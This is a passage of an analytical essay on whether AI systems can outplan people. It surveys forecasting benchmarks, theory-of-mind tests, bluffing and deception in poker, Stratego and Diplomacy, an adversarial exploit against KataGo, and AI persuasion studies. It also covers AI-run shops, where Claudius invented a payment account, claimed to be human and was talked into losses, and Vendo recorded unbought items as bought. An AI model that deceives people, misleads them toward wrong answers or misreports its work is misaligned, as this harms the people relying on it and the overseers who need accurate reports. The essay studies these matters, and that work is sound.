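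Other comparisons point the same way but have more problems. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model clearly behind the superforecasters. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and the superforecasters. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, on different questions from the AI systems, so the institute had to adjust for the difficulty of each set.

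Many ForecastBench questions also come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the AI systems can see the market price. *The copier line* calculates the score a system would get by just repeating that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than this, and after a correction for testing so many entries at once, none did significantly better. On a less strict test, the leading AI system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters both beat the price. So the best system probably adds useful information to the market price, while most of the others make it less accurate.

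Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, market prices shifted sharply towards the US central bank no longer raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. A system that follows market prices would have made the same mistake as the markets. Good Judgment sells forecasts by people, so it has a financial interest in how they compare with AI forecasts, as do the companies that sell AI forecasts.

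People and bots compete as individuals in the Metaculus Cup, on about 50 forecasting questions. In spring 2026, two people finished ahead of the best bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the summer contest on 20 August. A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who has since worked with an AI forecasting company, had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on political and social questions.

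*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. Calling the forecasting prediction already false is premature, because AI systems have only tied with the best people, not meaningfully outperformed them. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* suggests watching what happens next. If AI systems level off at about the standard of the best people, irreducible error would be a good explanation. If they keep improving, people were not near the limit of what can be predicted. Two rounds with a gap close to zero are too few to tell.

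Even if an AI system's forecasts were only as accurate as an expert's, a planner could use them to compare far more options. A forecast in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* took an AI system five minutes and cost $8, whereas a team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge thousands of dollars. At $8 each, AI forecasts for 500 possible plans would cost about $4,000.

### What would happen if?

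Forecasting tournaments test predictions of what will happen, but a planner needs to know what would happen if they acted. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it an open question whether AI systems are as good at these conditional forecasts.

Conditional forecasts are harder to test. Suppose a forecaster says that a strike will probably succeed if the union calls it in May, but the union calls it in June. Nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. Conditional forecasts can also mislead a planner who takes a correlation for a cause. Umbrella sales are high on wet days, so a forecaster could correctly say that rain is more likely if shops sell many umbrellas, but buying umbrellas won't bring rain. People face the same difficulty. The tournaments therefore show that machines can match experts at one part of planning, but not who is better at the rest.

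### Predicting a single choice

Elections and petrol prices depend on many people, whose oddities partly cancel out, but a plan might depend on what one person does. The most ambitious attempt to predict individual choices is Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues describe in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025). They further trained an open language model, Llama 3.1, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The experiments included gambling games, memory tests and exercises in learning which of several options gives the best rewards.

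They then had Centaur predict the choices of participants it had not seen in training. It did better than psychologists' specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared the two. On average, Centaur gave about 64% probability to the choice a person made, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

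So Centaur predicted people's choices better than the models psychologists had built for the purpose, but it was still often wrong. Some of its success may also come from regularities in the transcripts. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always give one particular answer. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, instead of the answer the new instructions required.

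The participants in these experiments had no reason to be unpredictable, but an opponent does, and can choose by tossing a coin. However, people still fall into habits when they know that someone is trying to predict them, and a planner rarely needs to predict every choice. For example, a thief who wants an empty house only needs to know that its owner goes to work on weekdays.

### What does the other person believe?

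Someone planning against people also has to keep track of what those people know. Psychologists test this ability in children with stories about false beliefs. In one type of story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag and cannot see inside it, reads the label. A child who understands false beliefs will say that Sam expects to find chocolate.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski gave models 40 tasks of this kind and counted a task as passed only if the model got every variant of it right. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. But Tomer Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) had already shown that such results could be fragile. When he changed the story so that the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam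 believed it contained chocolate, although Sam could see the popcorn. Ullman argued that a failure like this should count for more than a high average, since a model could get the usual version right by following a familiar pattern.

Other models could work out what somebody believed but often didn't use it to predict what that person would do, a failure similar to the one in the car wash problem. For *SimpleToM* (2024), Yuling Gu and colleagues wrote short stories such as one in which a shopper picks up a sealed tube of crisps that has gone mouldy inside. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly when asked whether the shopper knew about the mould, but it was right only about half the time on questions such as whether she would pay for the crisps or report the problem. The reasoning model o1-preview did much better.

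More reasoning has not always helped. In *The Decrypto Benchmark* (2025), Andrei Lupu and colleagues adapted two classic belief tests to a word-guessing game and found that the leading reasoning models of the time did worse than older models. Questions about what a person can see from where they stand were among the hardest in Tang's BrainBench.

OpenAI, Anthropic and others have since replaced the models that produced all of these results, and the newest models' scores on SimpleBench, which includes social questions, suggest that they would fail less often. But a high score on short stories would still leave some doubt about whether a model could predict people throughout a long plan. The reader of these stories learns exactly what Sam can see, but a planner in a real contest has to work out what people can see from what they say and do, and some of them may be lying.

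## Have machines beaten people at bluffing, bargaining and hidden information?

Programs have beaten strong human players at poker, Stratego and Diplomacy, which is evidence that planning against people doesn't require human insight. Poker is a better test of this than chess, where both players see the whole board, because planning against people often means guessing what they know when some of them may be lying. DeepMind (2022) draws the same contrast between chess and Stratego, a board game in which players usually learn what an enemy piece is only when it meets one of their own. In Diplomacy, another board game, players also have to win allies by talking to them.

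Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, explain why hidden information makes games harder. In chess, the right move leads to the best position. In poker, the value of a bet also depends on what the player would have done with other cards. If a player bets big only with good cards, everyone else learns to fold, and the good cards earn very little.

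### How practice produces bluffing

Suppose two copies of a program are playing for a $100 pot. The first copy is equally likely to get a strong card or a weak one, and only it can see which. It can bet another $100 or check. If it checks, it wins the pot with a strong card and loses it with a weak one. If it bets, the second copy can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in $100 of its own. The first copy always bets with a strong card, so the only question is how often it should bluff by betting with a weak one.

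| Weak cards it bluffs with | Average winnings if the second copy always folds | Average winnings if the second copy always calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $100 |
| Half | $75 | $75 |
| All | $100 | $50 |

Say the first copy begins by never bluffing. The second copy loses $100 whenever it calls, so it learns to fold. Now every bluff wins the pot, and the first copy learns to bluff more. Once it bluffs with more than half its weak cards, calling becomes profitable and the second copy starts to call. Bluffs then lose money, so the first copy cuts back. Each copy just does more of whatever has worked, without needing a theory of what the other is thinking.

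The two copies could repeat this cycle indefinitely. Training methods therefore average the strategies over time or damp the swings, so that the first copy ends up bluffing with half its weak cards. It then wins $75 on average whatever the second copy does. This strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes both seats equally often will at least break even in the long run, however well the opponent reads people.

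### Six-player poker

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus (2019) played no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, at tables of six. It worked in three steps:

1. Before the match, copies of Pluribus played one another, starting with random moves. The program kept checking how much its other options would have earned and made the better ones more likely. This took eight days on one server.
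2. During a hand, it searched a little way ahead. It allowed for each opponent switching between four styles of play: its own basic strategy and versions that folded, called or raised more often.
3. It worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets would not give away its cards, and then acted on the hand it had.

Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days, always against five professionals. *Rational AI* (2021) counts 13 different opponents in the published records. Pluribus won about five big blinds per hundred hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). That is a good rate for a professional, although the standard error was about half the win rate. *SpinGPT* (2025) notes that one top professional finished roughly even.

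The guarantee for two-player games does not extend to six-player games. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) explains that equilibria are much harder to compute with more players, and that a game can have many of them. The only evidence for Pluribus is that it won. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) adds that most players fold after the first round of betting, so a large share of six-player hands become contests between two players. Success at six-player poker is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of an ability to handle several people at once.

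### Stratego

Stratego involves far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which can be done in more than 10³³ ways, and tries to capture the other's flag. A higher-ranked piece normally beats a lower one, but the low-ranked Spy can capture the strongest piece, the 10, if the Spy attacks first.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned by playing itself, without studying human games. To keep it from cycling through the same strategies, the researchers took points off whenever it strayed from a reference strategy. Once its play settled, they made the new strategy the reference and repeated the process. DeepNash did not look ahead during games and had no explicit model of its opponent.

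In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest website for Stratego, which put it third among the site's players. In one game it chased an 8 with an unknown piece, as if that piece were the 10. Its opponent brought up the Spy to capture the supposed 10, but the piece was a Scout, a 2, and the opponent lost the Spy. In another game, which it also won, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8 but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, because it had uncovered most of the opponent's best pieces and revealed none of its own.

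DeepNash was still not better than the best people. Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, was. It also learned by self-play, but added a search during the game:

1. A second network, trained on the self-play games, guesses what the opponent's hidden pieces might be and produces many possible arrangements.
2. Ataraxos plays out its candidate moves against each arrangement.
3. It makes the moves that did well more likely and chooses from the adjusted probabilities.

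In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. The games were spread over three weeks so that he could study the program for weaknesses. He knew that it would not adapt to him, and he earned an extra $100 for every win. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. At that year's world championship, it won 38 of 40 games against attendees. It cost a few thousand dollars to train.

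The same approach works in Generals.io, which gives players less time to think than these games do. Two players move armies around a mostly hidden map and can feint on one side while attacking on the other. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors, rewarding it only for winning. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. But each turn lasts half a second, so some of its advantage may come from speed rather than better plans.

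### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then all write down their moves at the same time, and they are free to break their promises. Players need allies to do well, so they have to be good with people as well as tactics.

Self-play alone is a poor preparation for this, because copies of a program can settle on habits that people don't share. Meta therefore trained its program Cicero (2022) on about 40,000 games that people had played online, including their messages. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes it as a strategic planner combined with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. On each turn, Cicero

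1. predicted what every player would do, given the board and the conversation so far;
2. chose moves that would do well against those predictions without straying too far from how people play;
3. had the language model write messages that fitted the moves it planned for itself and hoped for from the other player;
4. filtered out messages that were nonsensical or would harm its position.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of the players was a program. Its average score was more than twice theirs, and it ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game.

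*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports on 24 more games of Diplomacy, each with two to four people and with copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20 of them, and the researchers concluded that its strategy was probably superhuman. That record is less impressive than it sounds, because the copies filled 99 of the 168 seats. If a win by any copy counted, they would have won about 14 games by playing only as well as the people.

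The researchers also told players in advance that one of them would be a computer and asked them to spot it. First-time opponents got an average F-score of 0.77, where 1 means catching every bot and accusing no people. This is weak evidence that people can tell the difference, since someone who called every other player a bot would have scored about 0.8. People who had played against Cicero before did better than first-time opponents. The study's main finding, that Cicero won more through strategy than through skill in communication, seems right.

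Diplodocus, a program related to Cicero, plays a version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, says he was struck that Diplodocus repeatedly found strategies experienced players would usually avoid. He hesitantly adopted some of them himself. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games.

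Diplomacy supports premise 3 more than poker or Stratego does, because a program that needs allies has to predict how people behave. A two-player bluffing game doesn't require this, since it has a strategy that is safe against any opponent. Cicero learned how people behave from records of their games, without living among them.

### A blind spot in Go

The best evidence for the objection comes from a game with no hidden information. KataGo, a Go program that taught itself much as AlphaGo's successors did, is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, just to beat KataGo.

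The adversary trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving on to stronger ones. It could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. With about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it learned to win 97% of games against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move and played well above human level. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72%. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs.

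In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. An ordinary player would notice the danger and save the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture, when it is too late.

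People can learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. With that handicap, a professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

KataGo's developer explains the likely cause in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the follow-up research. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it has few examples to learn from, and what it learns about other surrounded groups does not carry over well enough to rings. Beginners have seen far fewer games than KataGo, but they can defend against the trick once somebody explains it. The Dreyfus brothers predicted this kind of failure to generalise.

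#### Attempts to remove it

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had been starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. This stopped the original adversary, but a new one beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, training it against each new adversary in turn. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program, then won 81% of games when that program examined 512 positions per move.
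- They built a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. It fell for the ring trick too.

They found a second blind spot. KataGo failed to account for a rule against repeating an earlier position in one of the rare cases where the rule affects which move is best.

KataGo has continued to train since then, but no one seems to have published a test of the ring trick on a version newer than May 2024, so it is uncertain whether the weakness remains in 2026.

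In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one, but he had a handicap, so the result does not settle whether people can beat top Go engines on equal terms. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out the handicap. According to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had two free stones, worth about 17 points, and five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

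Shin lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points. He chose an opening that left KataGo little room to catch up. According to the newspaper, top players generally have to avoid fights with such a program to keep their lead. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that Shin won the last game by 11.5 points. This was a fine achievement, but it came from careful play with a large head start, not from a trick that KataGo couldn't detect.

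The ring trick shows that a program can be far better than people overall and still make a mistake that a beginner could learn to avoid. But human intuition might not have found the mistake. Players had been using KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their adversary did. The adversary also needed a huge number of games against an opponent that never changed. Niemeijer had only 20 games to find a weakness in Ataraxos, so his failure does not show that it has none.

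### Language models against people

Pluribus and Ataraxos can each play only a narrow set of games. General language models, which can attempt any game, have done worse. *SpinGPT* reports that, as of 2025, even frontier models could not play poker competently when told only the rules and the situation, partly because their training text contained few records of well-played hands.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared 216 people with language models, including GPT-4o, in a trading game played for real money. People and GPT-4o earned similar amounts. The models tended to make cautious, generous offers that others accepted, while people took more risks and paid more attention to fairness. No type of player, including a statistical program built for the game, averaged more than 80% of the best possible result.

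A model that gives too much away would be easy to take advantage of in a tougher negotiation. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) found a related problem. The study tested how well many models could predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion and similar games against language models, in most cases without knowing that their opponent was a model. The models usually predicted people better before the training that makes them helpful assistants than after it. After that training, they seem to have predicted what people should do rather than what they actually do.

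Talking to allies is another weak point. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared what people and models wrote in 1,000 rounds of Diplomacy negotiation. All the models fell short of people in offering reassurance and sharing personal thoughts, and extra training in reasoning may have made them less like human negotiators. But the study measured how closely the models resembled people, and a model could still win with an unusual negotiating style.

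Social-deduction games, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a traitor, combine lying with group discussion. Evidence on whether machines can beat people at these games is more limited, because many of the tests set models against each other or against simple programs. In AvalonBench (2023), ChatGPT won 22% of its games on the honest side against rule-based traitors, while a rule-based player in the same role won 38%. That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete, and the result doesn't show how GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 would do against people.

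The models in the poker and bargaining tests also played without help. An agent that is bad at poker could run a specialised poker program, just as a person who is bad at arithmetic uses a calculator. It might even train one, since Ataraxos cost only a few thousand dollars and Straka and colleagues have published their code.

### What carries over to real conflicts

The victories at poker and Stratego show that bluffing doesn't require insight into human psychology. They don't show that a machine could learn to deceive people in business or war by the same kind of practice, because it depends on three things that most real conflicts lack.

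Poker has a fixed set of rules. A professional who is losing to Pluribus can't unplug it, bring in a friend or go to the newspapers, but somebody in a real dispute might do all three. A strategy that is unbeatable within the rules offers no protection against moves outside them.

These games also have a clear score. Pluribus's success could be measured in chips and Ataraxos's by whether it captured the flag, but the two sides in a real dispute may not agree on who won.

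The third is practice. Straka and colleagues' simulator can run more than 40 million turns of Generals.io in a second. A person would need about eight months of nonstop play to get through that many. Nobody can replay a real conflict like that. Sokota and colleagues accept this limit and recommend their method for problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". A sealed-bid auction might qualify, since its rules are written down and its results are in money, but a hostage negotiation would not, because the simulator would need an accurate model of the hostage-taker.

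## How do models fare when dealing with people outside games?

In some studies of how models deal with real people outside games, a model tries to change somebody's mind. In others, it runs a small business or bargains over goods. Models have become extremely good at persuasion. They were very easy to fool when they first ran shops, and although they have improved, they still make odd mistakes.

### What makes a model persuasive?

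In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in ten-minute written debates against either another person or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics.

When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opposing side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one about 64% of the time. Without the details, GPT-4's lead was small enough to be chance, and human debaters were no more persuasive with them.

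The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal details than without them. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim after finding a calculation error. The study still shows that GPT-4 beat people when it had personal details, but not that it did so because of them.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had enough participants to separate the causes. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy out of 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. The leading models of the time shifted opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points. The table shows how much several changes added to the persuasive effect.

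| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal details about the listener | 0.4 points |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 points |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Replacing GPT-4o with a later version of about the same size | 3.5 points |

Personal tailoring mattered least, and some techniques from psychology backfired. For example, models that tried to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

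Facts persuaded people best, or at least statements that sounded like facts did. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, though, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that argued normally. Perhaps a model that has to make many claims runs short of true ones.

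Models can also practise persuasion, which they can't easily do with most real conflicts. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, it picked the most promising of at least 12 replies from the persuading model. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with the earlier version of GPT-4o. A conversation takes a few minutes and a survey can then measure its effect, so persuasion meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition better than war or diplomacy does.

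### Leading people to the wrong answer

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which quiz takers earned money for answering two-choice questions correctly. A persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with them and argued for an answer that was sometimes wrong. Human persuaders earned a bonus when they succeeded.

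When arguing for a wrong answer, Claude persuaded quiz takers 46% of the time, compared with 35% for human persuaders. Quiz takers got 70% of the questions right when working alone and 55% when Claude was misleading them.

Quiz takers became warier of Claude as the quiz went on. Its lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further one. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60% of the time instead of 73%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

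A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than people overall. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier studies and likewise found practically no average difference between models and people, though the result depended heavily on the model, the subject and the form of the conversation. Such tests have since included much stronger models and much stronger human opponents.

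### Against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison so far. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the human persuaders included four world champion debaters. The debaters chose the ten policies they thought they could argue best, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Both sides tried to persuade paid volunteers who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

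| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the coaching, the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and showed what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about a point, which could be chance. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated individual effect above the AI average.

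The researchers then limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI had been producing 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. So the AI matched some of the world's best debaters at their own pace, and its earlier lead had come from writing more.

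The human persuaders may have been at a slight disadvantage, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. But the result is still some evidence against premise 3. If planning against people depends on human insight, people should do best when they sense what the other person cares about. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, careful listening or their partner's values, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. However, people have little chance to use that sort of insight when typing to a stranger, and nobody has run the same contest face to face.

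The listeners were also poor judges of honesty. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

#### Money and time

In a further experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave listeners a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7p, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21p. Listeners gave up real money, but so little that the experiment hardly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

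Most of the change in opinion wore off. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the earlier experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, around 40% of the effect remained after one month. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably influenced a new decision four and a half months later.

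An AI would get the full effect of its persuasion if its plan required somebody to click a link or approve a payment that same afternoon, but it would have to keep persuading people if the plan required them to hold a new belief for a year.

### A shop in an office

In spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

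Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for dangerous goods, but it lost money:

- A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.
- It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and went on doing so after a customer pointed this out.
- An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, and others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs, and a large purchase of metal cubes to sell at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.
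- Customers talked it into discount codes, and it gave some things away, including a tungsten cube.

Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. If an item costs the shop $4 and sells for $5, that discount turns a $1 profit into a 25-cent loss. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius called this "an excellent point" and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

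The model made some errors without any prompting from customers. It told people to send money to an account it had made up, and it briefly claimed to be a person who would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

#### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks became rare in the second phase. Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It had a database of customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before ordering. It also had to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic counts this rule among the most useful changes and compares it to the checklists that stop human employees from repeating mistakes.

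A second agent acted as Claudius's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of the chief executive. Both agents used the same model, so the chief executive had the same weaknesses as Claudius.

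Customers could still cause trouble deliberately. One employee claimed, without evidence, that his part of the company had voted on a name for the chief executive. Claudius accepted the claim, wrongly treated the vote as an election for the job itself, and announced that a staff member called Mihir had won. Another employee reported shoplifting. Claudius proposed to message the thieves, though nobody knew who they were, and offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

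In a third case, an employee proposed fixing a price in advance for onions in January. Both agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound until somebody told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test Claudius, and they found several ways to get things for free.

### Newer shops and a market

According to Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, the office shop had become almost dull by June 2026. He doubts that people could run it much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He has a business interest in that conclusion, but about 25 Fortune journalists also tested one of his agents, Vendo, by asking it to buy supplies for a conference.

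People immediately tried to trick Vendo. It refused to buy firearms or marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior Fortune staff. Claudius would probably have been easier to fool. But models have long refused requests for illegal goods, so a forged invoice for something ordinary would have been a harder test.

Vendo had more trouble with the honest orders. Faced with dozens at once, it lost track of several and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods only just arrived in time.

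Andon Labs has also opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco under an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna interviewed and hired staff, who greet customers and stack shelves, but it made mistakes with their schedules and bought far too much of some things, including candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). Those reports date from the shop's first weeks in April, when Luna predicted a profit within three months and the founders thought this unlikely.

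Models seem to do better at bargaining. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Each agent interviewed its owner for less than ten minutes, then bargained with the other agents without asking the owner again. In the round that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and most participants were satisfied.

In two other rounds, some people had the strong model Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model represented them. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

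Project Deal suggests that someone who is getting the worse of a deal may not notice. It doesn't show that Opus could out-bargain a tough human negotiator, because the agents were bargaining with one another in a friendly office market.

### Why good persuaders are easily fooled

Part of the reason is that developers train models to be helpful. As a shopkeeper, Claudius had to balance the owner's instructions against customers' immediate requests, and it tended to give in to the customers. Anthropic suspects that it made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". In a persuasion experiment, the same habit helps the model, because the person it is trying to please is the researcher who told it to persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) asked four leading models to argue for immigration or against a minimum wage, and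 the models agreed to do so in every conversation.

Memory matters too. A 14-minute debate fits easily into the amount of text a model can take in at once, but months of shopkeeping don't, so Claudius had to rely on its notes. A customer whose trick failed on Monday could try a better one on Tuesday and tell colleagues what had worked, while Claudius could remember the first attempt only if it had written it down and looked it up. The quiz takers, by contrast, grew warier of Claude within ten questions.

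The hardest problem is telling an honest request from a manipulative one. A human shopkeeper can look at the customer or walk over to another department and ask whether there really was a vote. Claudius had little evidence except chat messages, where a lie looks much the same as the truth. It also couldn't refuse every odd request, because some of the tungsten cubes it stocked after one such request later made a profit.

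Suppose two in every hundred requests are tricks, and an agent flags 90% of the tricks but also 10% of the honest requests. Out of a thousand requests, it will flag 18 tricks and 98 honest requests. An owner who sees mostly honest customers being turned away will probably tell the agent to be less suspicious.

#### Which of these are failures of common sense?

Charging for a drink that is free nearby is a plain failure of common sense, and so is planning to write to thieves nobody has identified. The staff discount is also a failure of common sense, but it resembles the car wash mistake because Claudius could see the problem once somebody raised it. Within days, it was overlooking the problem again.

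Not knowing about the onion law is different, because hardly any adult knows about it. Losing track of orders is a fault of memory and organisation. Believing in an invented vote is harder to classify. New employees might well have taken a colleague's word for it, but most would have asked questions before announcing that the colleague's friend was now in charge.

Models give in to pleading customers mostly because of how they are trained. A developer who wanted a tougher negotiator could reward a model for profit instead of for pleasing people, as Anthropic suggests. Anyone who counts on a model giving in is therefore relying on a habit that its developer chose to train and could remove.

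### People who are on their guard

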